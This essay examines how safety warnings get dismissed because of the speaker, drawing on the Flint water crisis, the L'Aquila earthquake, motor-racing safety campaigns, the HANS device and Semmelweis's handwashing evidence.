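# Why correct safety warnings get dismissed because of who delivers them

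## What does it mean to dismiss a warning because of who gives it?

A safety warning is a claim that something is dangerous, made to someone who could act on it. That person may reject it because of the claim itself or because of who made it. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and accident investigators have all studied the second kind of rejection, partly because some of the people dismissed were right. The two kinds are hard to tell apart because every warning comes from someone, and people who lack rank often also lack data and money.

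The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is an example. In April 2014 the city, then under a state-appointed emergency manager, stopped buying water from Detroit and began drawing it from the Flint River, without treating it to keep it from pulling lead out of pipes. On 24 September 2015 Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at the city's Hurley Medical Center, announced that the percentage of Flint children with elevated lead in their blood had nearly doubled since the switch. Michigan Public (2015) reported that state health officials tried to discredit her. On 1 October the state health department confirmed her finding from its own records. The governor announced an action plan the next day, and two weeks later Flint switched back to Detroit water.

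The same warning was dismissed when it came from a local doctor and accepted, within eight days, when it came from a state agency. But a timeline that the news outlet Bridge Michigan built from released emails shows that more than the speaker changed that week. The agency's records covered every hospital in Flint, while the doctor had only Hurley's. On 29 September the *Detroit Free Press* published its own analysis of the state's figures and found that they supported the doctor. The county was threatening to bring in outside analysts and declare a public health emergency. The governor's staff also started asking about emergency measures on 29 September, two days before the agency agreed with the doctor.

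### The counterfactual test

Source discount is the part of a warning's rejection that would disappear if someone else had given the same warning in the same situation. To look for it, we ask what the same listener would have done if only the speaker had been different, with the message, data, date and burden of acting unchanged.

Dismissing a warning because of who gives it is a matter of degree. Suppose a regulator would act on a memo with probability 0.7 if a department head sent it and 0.3 if a resident did. The source discount is the difference, 0.4. The regulator would fail to act on the resident's memo with probability 0.7, but 0.3 of that would remain even if the department head had sent it. The discount depends on which senders are compared, so a claim about it has to name them, such as a resident and a department head, or an outside scientist and a staff scientist.

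Because we can't rerun history, applying the test to a real case requires a stand-in, such as a second person who gave nearly the same message at nearly the same time, or a document in which the hearer cites the speaker as the reason for dismissing the warning. Some speakers deserve less belief than others, so a positive result does not show that the hearer was unfair. How much less belief a speaker deserves is a probability problem, covered later.

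The Michigan Civil Rights Commission asked this kind of question about Flint as a whole. In its *MCRC Executive Summary*, it asked whether the crisis could have happened in Birmingham, Ann Arbor or East Grand Rapids, three better-off Michigan cities, and answered no. It did not accuse any official of racist intent, but blamed a long history of segregation, which had left a mostly non-white city with little political clout. That may well be true, but imagining a different city changes far more than who gives the warning. A richer, self-governing city might never have switched to untreated river water, in which case its residents would have had no warning to give.

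People usually discount a speaker because of status, tone or cultural position, and the emails in Bridge Michigan's timeline include examples of all three. The example of status involves Miguel Del Toral, a drinking-water specialist at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who wrote a memo in June 2015 about high lead in Flint homes and the missing corrosion treatment. A state health official told her superiors that he had "acted outside his authority". She was objecting to his standing, meaning his recognised right to be heard on the matter, and her objection did not address the lead readings. The governor's deputy press secretary objected to tone on the day of the hospital's announcement, remarking that the doctors were pointing to individual children, "a very emotional approach". Cultural position means how a speaker relates to the values and identity of the people being warned.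 The governor's chief of staff appealed to it two days later, writing that "the anti everything group" had now turned to lead.

People also dismiss warnings because they suspect the speaker's interests. While Hanna-Attisha was presenting her results, a manager in the health department wrote that "a little science and a lot of politics" were driving the affair. Such a suspicion implies that the speaker would have raised the alarm whether or not anything was wrong. This is sometimes a fair point, as when a company reports a fault in a rival's product, but it can also be an excuse for not looking at the data. A hearer can check the suspicion by asking what the speaker stands to gain and then looking at the data.

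Officials who made remarks like these clearly had noticed who was speaking, but they may have dismissed the warnings for other reasons. People who have already made up their minds will use whatever objection is available.

### Rival explanations

Before concluding that a warning was dismissed because of who gave it, an investigator has to consider four other explanations: the evidence was weak at the time, action was costly, the claim conflicted with accepted theory, or the warning never reached anyone who could decide. There is some evidence for each of them in the Flint case.

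The state seemed to have the stronger evidence. The hospital had compared two partial years, while the health department had looked at five full ones and seen only the usual summer rise in blood lead. The official water tests also looked passable. Regulators judge a city by its 90th percentile, the level that nine samples in ten do not exceed, and Flint's was 11 parts per billion, below the federal action level of 15. Both defences proved weak. Michigan's auditor general later found the sampling flawed because the regulators could not be sure that the homes they tested had lead pipes. Within hours of the announcement, Robert Scott, who managed the department's lead data, tried to recreate the hospital's numbers and also saw a rise, though a smaller one. He sent the spreadsheet to a colleague, commenting that it was "not for the public".

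The money at stake can also put listeners off a warning, no matter who gives it. When General Motors took its engine plant off the city's water in October 2014, Flint expected to lose $400,000, according to CBS News. According to a briefing copied to the governor in September 2015, replacing the city's lead service lines would cost $60 million or more over fifteen years.

The warning also contradicted the agencies' beliefs that blood lead rises each summer with dust from old paint, and that a water system in compliance with the federal lead rule is safe. Four days after the hospital's announcement, the director of the health department asked his staff for "a strong statement with a demonstration of proof" that the levels were nothing unusual. Officials who hold a theory that firmly can dismiss a professor as easily as a resident. The agencies had also dismissed Marc Edwards, a professor at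 Virginia Tech, who had reported very high lead in the water in August.

As for the channel, an official task force found that the governor's office had relied on incorrect information from two of its departments until early October 2015, despite outside experts and months of complaints, as Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016) recounts. A governor who never receives a warning cannot have discounted its source. His subordinates may have, though. The line about Del Toral's authority went up to the health department's front office in a summary of the whole lead question, so a discount made low down can turn into a failed channel further up. It matters whose decision one is explaining. (Some warnings never set out at all, because people who expect no hearing keep quiet; researchers call this organisational silence, and it has a section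 of its own.)

### What makes a warning correct

Giampaolo Giuliani, an Italian technician, measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and believed he could use it to forecast earthquakes. In the spring of 2009 he issued warnings in the region around L'Aquila. Officials publicly contradicted him, and after one warning for an area to the south-east proved false, they obtained an injunction to silence him. A week later, on 6 April, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck L'Aquila and killed 307 people, according to Physics World.

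The scientific record doesn't fit the story of a low-ranking man who was right and was silenced by experts. The Italian government asked an International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting to assess how far earthquakes can be predicted. The commission found Giuliani's results unsatisfactory and noted two false forecasts, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Resources' *Scientists Sentenced to 6 Years in Prison for "Optimizing" Uncertainty*; he had published no peer-reviewed papers on radon. Geophysicists interviewed for Scientific American's *Did a Technician Accurately Forecast the L'Aquila Earthquake* said that decades of radon research had produced no concrete evidence, and that the gas escapes often enough to cause far too many false alarms. In DW's *Unforeseeable Disaster*, the German seismologist Rainer Kind said that a method becomes reliable when it has repeatedly predicted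 earthquakes.

A warning is correct only if the danger was real and the evidence the hearer had, or could easily have got, gave good reason to act or at least to look. The outcome alone is not enough to make it correct. Nor does a good outcome make a warning a false alarm, which is a warning of a danger that was not there. If mechanics replace a cracked part after a warning and nothing goes wrong, they never find out whether the old part would have failed.

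Hindsight bias makes these dismissals harder to judge, because people who know how something turned out overrate how predictable it was. Bridge Michigan's annotators, who worked carefully from dated emails, still describe two sets of official assurances from July 2015 as very troubling "in hindsight". An official who read those assurances in July saw a city within the federal limit and could not know which of that month's complaints would end in a national emergency. Selection adds to the problem because warnings that come to nothing rarely get an inquiry. A collection of vindicated warnings therefore makes every sceptic look foolish and doesn't show how many other alarms the same sceptics rightly ignored.

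Dated documents are the best protection available against hindsight. By 24 September 2015, when Hanna-Attisha made her warning public, Michigan's regulators knew that Flint had no corrosion control, an EPA specialist and a university team had both reported lead in the water, and the state's own files contained the rise in children's blood lead. Her warning was correct, both in hindsight and on the evidence available to the state at the time. General Motors' decision to stop using Flint's water a year earlier was a weaker sign, because it concerned engine parts and the briefing paper that the governor received that month did not mention lead.

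### Testimonial injustice and reasonable distrust

Philosophers use a narrower concept, testimonial injustice, for part of this. Miranda Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) illustrates it with the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion with "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker allows that he may mean well, and may think he is helping a distressed young woman see things more objectively. But he still gives her word less credit because she is a woman, and so he misses the truth about his son.

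Fricker calls the central case of testimonial injustice an "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit". The hearer believes the speaker less than the evidence warrants because of prejudice against a social group she belongs to. In the worst cases the same prejudice affects a person across work, law and politics, as racial prejudice does. Fricker also recognises local cases that bear more directly on technical warnings, such as journal referees who dogmatically dislike one research method, or a scientific conference where most delegates assume that philosophers of science are out of touch.

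On Fricker's account, reasonable distrust does not wrong the speaker. A hearer has to match belief to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth, and may use sound generalisations about kinds of speaker as a rough guide. Some mistakes don't wrong the speaker either. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a fellow academic, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his views on moral philosophy. He is in fact an ethicist employed in a medical department. Fricker considers this an innocent error, and holds that even if the ethicist had searched the web carelessly, her mistake would be stupid but not unjust.

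The counterfactual test would still detect that mistake, because the same remarks would have been better received from a known ethicist. Source discount is therefore the broader idea. It covers prejudice, honest error and well-founded caution, and leaves blame to be judged later. Fricker also gives less attention to people who receive too much credit, since being overrated does not usually wrong them. In matters of safety, too much credit can do as much damage as too little. Flint's residents suffered because the governor's office trusted its own departments too much and the residents too little.

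### Three verdicts

A rejected warning can support one of three verdicts. The evidence of source discount is strong when a close comparison or a document from the time points to the speaker as the reason, and other explanations cannot account for the rejection on their own. The evidence is mixed when the speaker seems to have mattered but another explanation fits the record about as well. The rejection was mostly due to another cause when the warning would probably have been rejected no matter who gave it.

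L'Aquila belongs under the last heading. Predicting earthquakes from radon remained unproven even though Georges Charpak, a Nobel laureate in physics, also promoted it. It is less clear whether the authorities would have taken a laureate to court.

The evidence from Flint is mixed. Officials did put their objections to the speakers in writing, and the hospital's finding was sound. But Bridge Michigan's *Disaster Day by Day* shows that high standing had not been enough to get a warning acted on a year earlier. On 14 October 2014, the day after General Motors announced that it was leaving the city's water, the governor's deputy legal counsel called a return to Detroit water urgent. His chief legal counsel, whose mother lived in Flint, agreed. The city stayed on the river for another twelve months. The two lawyers' warning was not quite the same as the hospital's, because they were worried about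 bacteria, chlorine and cost. Scott's spreadsheet is a closer match. He was an insider who used the department's own data and reached a finding much like the doctor's, but on the day it mattered his result reached only a colleague, by email.

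## How were warnings about deaths in motor racing received?

The governor's lawyers had high standing but could not get Flint to stop using river water. Jackie Stewart had even more standing in his own field. The Scottish driver won the Formula One world championship in 1969, 1971 and 1973, yet many British racing followers disliked him for insisting that the sport was killing drivers who could have lived.

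### Spa and the boycotts

Stewart's campaign began with a crash in June 1966 at the Belgian Grand Prix at Spa-Francorchamps, a very fast circuit of public roads. Rain flooded part of the track on the opening lap. Stewart left the road at about 165 mph, hit a telephone pole and a shed, and came to rest in a farm building with the steering column pinning his leg and petrol running into the cockpit. No rescue crew came. Graham Hill and Bob Bondurant, who had gone off the road nearby, got him out. He waited for an ambulance in the back of a pickup truck, then lay on a stretcher on the dirty floor of the first-aid centre. The driver taking him to hospital in Liège then got lost.

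Afterwards he asked for crash barriers, run-off areas, fire crews and proper medical care, all of which would have helped him that day. He also wanted seat belts and full-face helmets to be compulsory. In the meantime he brought his own doctor to races and taped a spanner to his steering shaft. He worked largely through the Grand Prix Drivers' Association (GPDA), which drivers had founded in 1961.

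In 1969 the GPDA refused to race at Spa without barriers in the places it had listed. Spa's officials thought the notice too short, according to the British monthly Motor Sport, and the race did not take place. Later that season the circuit's owners met most of the drivers' demands, the magazine's correspondent reported in *Continental Notes, June 1970*, and the Grand Prix returned for a year. The drivers then turned to the Nürburgring in Germany, whose owners had promised a list of improvements by July 1970 and had finished about a third of them, according to *The Crusading Days of Jackie Stewart* (Twitchen, 2023). Faced with another boycott, the German automobile club moved its race to Hockenheim. In 1971 the sport's governing body, the Commission Sportive Internationale (CSI), itself barred the Grand Prix from Spa.

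Within five years of the crash, the drivers were getting much of what they wanted, but they also faced a great deal of abuse.

### The attacks in Motor Sport

Much of the criticism came from Denis Jenkinson, Motor Sport's Continental Correspondent. He had competed himself, winning a world title in 1949 as a sidecar passenger and navigating for Stirling Moss when Moss won the 1955 Mille Miglia, a thousand-mile race on Italian roads.

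Jenkinson first attacked the drivers' courage, which had no bearing on whether a barrier would stop a car. In *Continental Notes, May 1969*, written after the Spa cancellation, he said he had always thought a Grand Prix driver had "GUTS" and was no longer sure. He offered to arrange private knitting lessons for any who wanted them, "using special needles without sharp points". He did not single out Stewart, and he also mocked the car constructors, offering to send them the rules for kart racing. Others made the charge to Stewart's face. Stewart recalled in Motor Sport's *Chapter Five* that Innes Ireland, a former Grand Prix winner, flapped his elbows at him in the pit lane and made chicken noises. A spectator writing in *The price of racing* remembered people calling Stewart "Granny".

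By 1972 Jenkinson was attacking Stewart's manner. In *Continental Notes, June 1972* he called him a "beady-eyed little Scot" whose "pious whinings" had brainwashed young drivers and driven the Belgian Grand Prix from Spa. In the same passage, though, he explained what would have satisfied him. If Stewart had simply said that he'd had a nasty experience at Spa and would never go back, Jenkinson would have accepted it and dropped the subject. He admired Colin Chapman, the head of the Lotus team, for leaving the Le Mans 24-hour race in a fury and never returning. That suggests he objected less to how Stewart spoke than to his recruiting other drivers. (Experiments that vary only the tone of a warning, which come later, are a better guide to the effect of manner than one columnist's temper.)

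In the same column, Jenkinson objected to Stewart's standing. In March 1972 Stewart had taken a GPDA petition for a complete boycott of Spa to the sports-car drivers at Sebring, in Florida. Jenkinson accepted that Stewart had every right to act as he liked in Grand Prix racing, but asked in capital letters what long-distance sports-car racing had to do with him. He wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Stewart had never been a serious competitor in it. Jenkinson was wrong, because Stewart had won a twelve-hour sports-car race in 1966 and come second in a six-hour one at Brands Hatch in 1967. Stewart had also driven a Ferrari at the Nürburgring 1,000-kilometre meeting in 1965, as he mentioned in a later interview, *In the hot seat*. Even if Stewart had never raced sports cars seriously, the objection would have been weak, because both kinds of car used the same road at Spa and passed the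 same telephone poles.

Suspicions about Stewart's interests came mainly from readers. In *Letters from readers, July 1972*, one called him racing's "self-appointed dictator". Stewart defended himself in the August issue, but in *Letters from readers, September 1972* a second reader accused him of using drivers' deaths to make money through his articles in the *Sunday Times*. Another thought it indefensible to publish a photograph of a driver's grieving widow. Selling a diary about dead friends may be in poor taste, but it is not evidence that Spa was safe. Drivers' obvious interest was in staying alive, and they gave up a weekend's work when they boycotted a race.

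These letters are a poor sample of opinion. W. J. Tee, the managing director of *Motor Sport*, took Jenkinson's side in print. Jenkinson wrote in *The interest in GP racing*, the year after the worst of the row, that readers had overwhelmed him with responses when he was "down-right rude to Jackie Stewart", and that the management had decided not to run his analysis of them. The weekly *Autosport* supported the drivers over both Spa and the Nürburgring.

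### Jenkinson's defence, and who would pay

Jenkinson thought it "manifestly absurd" to call him an enemy of all safety measures. In *Continental Notes, August 1972* he said he opposed hasty decisions after accidents. He approved of a new chicane at the Nürburgring, because cars had been almost airborne when they reached the brow before the pits, and of a steel barrier at Clermont-Ferrand on a bend above a valley. He objected to barriers across old escape roads, because a driver who made a mistake there now had nowhere to go. He also described standing behind a barrier at Monte Carlo when a car slid into it. A friend said the barrier had saved them both, and Jenkinson replied that he would never have stood there without it. He had identified a real problem, which is that people take more risks when they feel protected.

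He also made a technical case about Spa in *Ban the Belgian GP* (1971). He blamed two of the four serious crashes at the 1960 meeting on broken Lotus parts, and the 1966 crashes on poor driving, on tail-heavy cars and on tyres that lost their grip in standing water. Other drivers had crossed the same flooded stretches and stayed on the road. This is a reasonable account of why cars left the track, but it does not address what happened to the drivers afterwards. Stewart's complaint was largely about that, since a driver might need to be cut out of his car whatever had caused the crash.

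The drivers' disagreements did not help their case. Weeks after the 1969 boycott, seven men who had driven Grand Prix cars at Spa entered the sports-car race there, according to *Continental Notes, June 1969*. One was Jo Bonnier, a leading figure in the GPDA and its safety campaign. A sceptic could fairly ask how dangerous the circuit was if Bonnier would race there in May. Jenkinson also suspected that a Belgian faction wanted the Grand Prix moved for its own profit and had used the drivers as scapegoats. He named nobody, so the theory is hard to check.

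The underlying disagreement was about values. Jenkinson accepted that racing killed people. He wrote in 1970 that it was "bloody dangerous" and that this made it exciting. In 1968 Geoffrey Charles, the motoring correspondent of *The Times*, had warned that removing the dangers would destroy the sport's appeal. Twitchen's study quotes both men. Someone with this view can believe every word of a safety warning and still reject it, so a more credible speaker would not change their mind.

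Circuit owners had a financial reason to resist. Louis Stanley, who ran the BRM team for which Stewart drove in 1966, recalled that they regarded extra measures such as more medical staff as a needless expense when the CSI's rules did not require them. The teams were in no position to insist, because circuit owners were often also the promoters who paid their starting and prize money. *Sir Jackie Stewart Campaigner* (Dove Publishing, 2012) recalls that track owners forced to rebuild corners and provide run-off areas applauded Jenkinson's outbursts. The journalist who wrote it had long links with Stewart's team, so he is not a neutral witness, but the owners' motive is easy to believe. Jenkinson too complained that people proposed drastic alterations to circuits without asking who would pay for them.

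### What a champion's status could buy

Stewart was ridiculed despite his success, and some people held that success against him. S. O. M. Austin, a reader, complained in *Fair Comment* that Stewart's letter to the magazine sounded as if he outranked Jenkinson, who had loved and competed in motor sport since long before anyone had heard of Stewart's elder brother. Austin wrote that a world champion had great influence and ought to use it with maturity. Tee said he printed Austin's letter because it "so perfectly expresses my personal point of view", and he closed the correspondence with it. Jenkinson had told Stewart in June that he lacked the experience to speak about sports cars, and now Tee and Austin criticised him for relying on the experience he did have.

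Stewart's status did give him bargaining power. According to Formula 1's *Hall of Fame*, he could never have had such influence without being a truly great driver. This is the sport's official tribute and flatters him, but the boycotts also suggest that his status mattered. Spectators paid to see the stars, so promoters suffered when the stars stayed at home. Opponents understood this and argued that races could go ahead without them. Jenkinson pointed out that the Italians had once run their Grand Prix without the big names, and a reader of *Autosport* suggested replacing "Stewart and Co" with younger men from the junior formulas.

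The GPDA's early safety campaign got almost nowhere, even though its first chairman, Stirling Moss, was as celebrated as any driver of his day. The drivers made progress later, when they were willing to withdraw from races together and had a place in the governing body. The CSI imposed the 1971 ban, and *Continental Notes, May 1971* records that Bonnier was by then on the CSI sub-committee that advised on Spa, alongside the manager of Monza and men connected with the Nürburgring and Spa.

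### Was it one man's crusade?

The official tribute calls Stewart's work a "one-man safety crusade". To test that claim, Twitchen read every issue of *Autosport* and *Motor Sport* from 1965 to 1975, along with histories, drivers' memoirs and the archive of *The Times*. He also drew on interviews with six men who had raced in Formula One between the 1950s and the 1970s. He concludes that Stewart was important but that many others also worked to make the sport safer.

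Stewart himself said that Bonnier had done more to save lives than anyone else in the sport's history. In 1967 Stanley created the Grand Prix Medical Service, a lorry with an operating theatre in its trailer, which *Autosport* later credited with saving as many as ten lives. Michael Henderson, a doctor, published a book in 1968 on the forces on the body in a crash. Many drivers believed it was safer to be thrown clear of a car than to be strapped into it. Henderson showed the opposite, and Twitchen says that his finding persuaded the CSI to make harnesses compulsory. Graham Hill's widow, Bette, wrote to *Motor Sport* in 2000 that her husband had inspected circuits before races at his own expense, and that it hurt the family to see him forgotten.

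Twitchen gives three reasons why so many people succeeded at about the same time. The first was television, which showed burning cars to people at home. After Jo Siffert burned to death at Brands Hatch, Stewart remarked that it had taken a live camera to get anything done. The second was sponsorship. In 1968 the CSI let companies from outside the motor trade put their names on cars, and a cigarette company did not want its name on a wreck. The third was that ideas of manliness changed. In the 1950s the wartime pilot was the model for racing drivers, but by the late 1960s a man could care about style, comfort and his own survival without losing face.

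The study shows that these changes happened more convincingly than it shows how much each one contributed. They all gathered pace together, and Twitchen does not compare the sport with a series that lacked television or sponsors. Sponsorship also does not fully fit the dates, since Stanley's lorry and the GPDA's working parties on safety date from 1967, before outside sponsors arrived. The *Autosport* columnist whom Twitchen quotes on sponsors' fears was worried about a car flying into the crowd, which the sport had tried to prevent since 1903.

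His account still helps to judge how much the messenger mattered. Stewart was the same man in 1967 and 1973, but the response to him changed. Responses to warnings from other people can also stand in for the counterfactual test. When Stanley, a team owner, brought his medical lorry to Silverstone in 1967, an official told him that he did not believe in "mollycoddling any fellow". Jenkinson traced the "hysteria" about Spa to newspaper reports of 1960, five years before Stewart entered Formula One. Henderson, who had measurements and asked for something cheap, got his way quickly.

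In the column that mocked Stewart, Jenkinson also praised the constructors' association for its "perfectly sound" ideas for making cars safer in an accident. But those ideas would not have deprived him of Spa, so the difference in his response may not have been due to who was speaking. Stewart's warnings were rejected mostly for other reasons, chiefly cost and a belief that danger belonged in the sport. Stewart's manner and fame probably made the quarrel nastier and lost him some sympathy among readers, but there is no sign that the circuits would have acted faster for someone meeker.

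### The HANS device

Safer circuits and full harnesses still left drivers exposed to a different injury, basilar skull fracture, which is a break at the base of the skull, where it meets the spine. In a head-on crash, the belts stop the driver's body, but the head, made heavier by a helmet, keeps moving. This stretches the neck, and the pull can break the skull. The injury is often fatal even when the cockpit is intact.

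The HANS device (short for head and neck support) is a stiff collar that sits behind the neck, with two arms that run down over the chest under the shoulder belts. Short straps connect it to the sides of the helmet. In a crash, the belts hold the collar against the body and the straps stop the head from continuing forward. The collar and shoulders take much of the load that the neck would otherwise carry.

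Jim Downing, an American sports-car champion, and his brother-in-law Robert Hubbard, a biomechanical engineer at Michigan State University, began working on the HANS device, a head and neck restraint, after a friend, Patrick Jacquemart, died of a fracture at the base of the skull while testing a car in 1981. Hubbard had done crash research at General Motors. They had a prototype by the mid-1980s, and in sled tests with crash dummies in 1989 it cut the pull on the neck by roughly 80 per cent. The established makers of safety equipment declined to produce it. The two men set up their own company and sold very few during the 1990s.

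Drivers said that the collar was bulky, dug into their shoulders and kept them from turning their heads freely. Some feared that it would slow them down climbing out of a burning car, a sensible worry in a sport where people had burned to death on camera. Dale Earnhardt, seven times champion of NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, found it restrictive and would not wear it. After three other NASCAR drivers, Adam Petty, Kenny Irwin and Tony Roper, died of head and neck injuries in 2000, most of their colleagues still did not wear one.

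On 18 February 2001 Earnhardt hit the wall on the last lap of the Daytona 500 and died of a basilar skull fracture. NASCAR officials first pointed to a broken lap belt. An independent expert, Barry Myers of Duke University, concluded that Earnhardt would have died even if the belt had held, because nothing restrained his head. By August, 41 of the 43 drivers at a race in Michigan were wearing a head restraint, although NASCAR had only encouraged them to. NASCAR made restraints compulsory in October, after another fatal crash in a smaller stock-car series. CART, which ran single-seater races in America, required the HANS on oval tracks in 2001, and Formula One made it compulsory in 2003.

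The inventors' status as outsiders may not fully explain why NASCAR drivers resisted the HANS. Hubbard was an academic and Downing came from sports cars rather than stock cars, so a NASCAR driver might have felt that neither man understood his job. But Downing was a racing driver who wore the device himself, and it also had more prestigious backers. After Roland Ratzenberger and Ayrton Senna died at the San Marino Grand Prix in 1994, Formula One's governing body and Mercedes looked for ways to protect drivers' heads. They considered airbags, chose the HANS, and helped develop a smaller version that fitted a Grand Prix cockpit. That work was well advanced before Earnhardt's death, but most NASCAR drivers still would not wear the device.

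The redesign also suggests that some of the complaints about comfort were true. Drivers kept complaining after the device became compulsory, and at the 2003 Malaysian Grand Prix Justin Wilson had to retire from the race because his HANS was causing him so much pain. The fear of being trapped was harder to settle, because drivers could picture a fire more easily than a stretched neck, and sled tests did not measure how fast anyone could get out.

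Earnhardt's death added little to what was known about the physics. Hubbard and Downing had been giving the same explanation for more than a decade, and everyone in the garage could remember the three deaths of the year before. Drivers who had ignored all of that started wearing the collar within months, although the same two men were selling it. So they had rejected it mostly because they disliked and feared the device, not because of who was selling it. If anyone's status changed their minds, it was probably Earnhardt's, since nobody in stock-car racing could call him soft.

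## Did medicine ignore correct warnings because of who gave them?

Just as Hubbard and Downing had sled tests to show sceptical racing drivers, Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor working in Vienna in the 1840s, had the death registers of a very large maternity hospital. His name has become a byword for the expert nobody would listen to, and some writers call the habit of rejecting new findings on principle the "Semmelweis reflex". The popular version of his story is partly wrong. In it, he proved that doctors were killing mothers with unwashed hands, and they rejected him because he was junior, foreign and rude. The dates do not fit the claim that his rudeness was a cause, and other parts of the story need correcting too.

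### The two clinics in Vienna

Childbed fever, an infection that killed women within days of giving birth, was far more common in one of the hospital's two maternity clinics than in the other. Doctors and medical students worked in the First Clinic, and midwives and their pupils in the Second. The hospital assigned new arrivals to the clinics on alternate days, except for a stretch at weekends when the First Clinic took everyone. The two groups of mothers should therefore have been much alike. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) compares the arrangement to a randomised trial.

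Semmelweis became an assistant in the First Clinic in July 1846 and began testing the existing explanations for the deaths there. He ruled out overcrowding because the Second Clinic was more crowded, and weather because it was the same at both clinics. Some people blamed the deaths on fear of a priest who rang a bell as he walked through the First Clinic on his way to the dying. Semmelweis asked him to change his route and stop ringing the bell, but women kept dying as before.

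In 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a pathologist Semmelweis knew, died after a cut to the finger during an autopsy, and the findings in his body matched those in the dead mothers. Doctors and students came to the First Clinic from the dissecting room, while the midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors were carrying "cadaveric matter" on their hands. From about the middle of May he made doctors and students wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they entered the ward.

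*Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* (Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, 2025) gives the number of mothers who died before and after the change. The table also includes the Second Clinic's births for 1847, from Lynøe and colleagues.

| Year | First Clinic (doctors and students) | Second Clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847 | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
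| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

The 1848 figures are the convincing ones, because the gap between the clinics had closed, but Semmelweis did not publish them until 1861. Other doctors saw the 1847 figures, which were less clear. Over the last seven months of that year, with the chlorine wash in force, the First Clinic still lost 3 per cent of its mothers. That autumn, staff examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb and then examined other women in labour, who caught childbed fever and died. Semmelweis realised that living patients could also be a source of infection, and ordered staff to wash between examinations as well. That rule was in force throughout 1848.

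### Did his manner turn people against him?

Ferdinand von Hebra, a Viennese doctor who supported Semmelweis, announced Semmelweis's first results in a medical journal in December 1847. The journal invited the heads of maternity clinics across Europe to confirm or refute them, and most of the replies were negative. Professor Levy in Copenhagen thought the trace of matter under a doctor's fingernails was too small to kill anyone, and that the fall in deaths could be a statistical fluctuation. Johann Klein, Semmelweis's superior, also put the fall down to natural variation.

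Semmelweis did little to change their minds. In 1849 he turned down an invitation to present his findings to the Vienna Medical Society, and Josef Skoda, a professor, spoke on his behalf. Klein refused to extend Semmelweis's appointment. Semmelweis left Vienna in October 1850 and went home to what is now Budapest, where he published nothing more on childbed fever until 1857.

Semmelweis's famous attacks on his opponents began in 1861, the year his book came out. In open letters from 1861 and 1862, quoted in Schreiner's *Ignaz Semmelweis* (2020), he called his opponents murderers and one of them, Friedrich Scanzoni, a "medical Nero". He wrote that he would rather remove every professor of obstetrics who believed in epidemics than let more mothers die. As Schreiner suspects, the letters may well have hardened opinion against the book, but Levy and Klein had rejected Semmelweis's findings some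 thirteen years before he wrote them.

Schreiner also thinks that established physicians could not accept such a charge from a young assistant who was "a foreigner to boot". If that had been the main obstacle, Hebra and Skoda should have had more success, since both were leading figures in Viennese medicine. But most of the profession remained sceptical even though both men put the case publicly. This comparison comes close to the counterfactual test, but it has two weaknesses: everyone knew whose idea it was, and, according to Schreiner, Hebra and Skoda spoke only of corpses and left out infection from living patients, so their version of the claim was weaker. The American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes had reported success with disinfection in 1843 and, according to Schreiner, met with the same enmity, though he was not a foreigner in his own country.

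### Premature results and eminent opponents

Lynøe and colleagues blame Hebra's announcement for much of the trouble. It appeared before Semmelweis had worked out that living patients could spread the disease, so it attached his name to a theory that could not explain that autumn's deaths. They think the 1848 results would have persuaded more people.

They also point to an error in Semmelweis's figures, which put the death rate for the first five months of 1847, before handwashing began, at 5.6 per cent. One of his tables gives 912 births for February, but the other months had about 300 each, and the death rate printed for February fits about 312. Correcting the number raises the earlier rate to 7.8 per cent, so the fall to 3 per cent was steeper than it seemed. The error matters less than they suggest, because the table comes from his 1861 book. Levy wrote long before it appeared, and Klein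 ran the clinic and could count its births himself.

Their main point about timing is stronger. In 1841 the monthly death rate had ranged from 0.74 to 22.55 per cent. A doctor who had seen swings like that and knew nothing of modern statistics had some reason to doubt that seven better months meant anything. He had much less reason by the end of 1848, but only people close to the clinic had the new figures, including Klein, who was still not convinced.

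Lynøe and colleagues call this resistance "eminence-based", meaning that doctors deferred to senior men instead of looking at the results. Klein did use his seniority. The medical faculty agreed to Skoda's proposal for a commission to evaluate the trial, but Klein, who was not on it, protested, and the ministry stopped the commission from starting work. Deference is a weaker explanation for why most of Europe's obstetricians were unpersuaded, because Semmelweis also had eminent supporters. All three authors have written against the medical mainstream on shaken babies, and they cite that dispute as a modern parallel, so they may be inclined to see deference where others would see honest disagreement.

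Their article answers the philosopher Zuzana Parusniková. By their account, she argued in 2023 that Semmelweis was unable to communicate with his colleagues, whose main objection was to his insistence that every case of childbed fever had the same single cause. They accept that the single cause was part of the problem. Most doctors on the Continent blamed disease on miasma, or bad air, and expected an illness to have several causes. But they do not accept that he couldn't communicate. His argument with Levy was largely rational, and his book records exchanges with at least twenty professors and directors. They argue that he kept quiet because he expected time to "break a path for the truth".

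Semmelweis's claim was also painful to accept. If he was right, doctors had killed thousands of their patients, and midwives were safer. Gustav Michaelis, a professor in Kiel who accepted the claim, killed himself in 1848 after concluding that he was responsible for many deaths, including his cousin's. Many doctors took up the chlorine wash while rejecting the theory behind it, which suggests that they objected less to Semmelweis than to what he said about them. Lynøe and colleagues therefore think he should have presented the wash as a "black box", showing that it worked without explaining why.

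Joseph Lister's reception partly supports the view that surgeons' acceptance depended on more than evidence. Around 1870 the British surgeon reported that antiseptic treatment cut deaths after operations. His before-and-after comparison involved 75 patients, while Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence for handwashing came from thousands of patients in two parallel clinics. Surgeons still accepted Lister's method quickly. He concentrated on the air above the wound, which suited believers in miasma and avoided blaming surgeons' hands. But he could also draw on the French chemist Louis Pasteur's work on microbes, so the evidence had improved as well as the tact with which it was presented.

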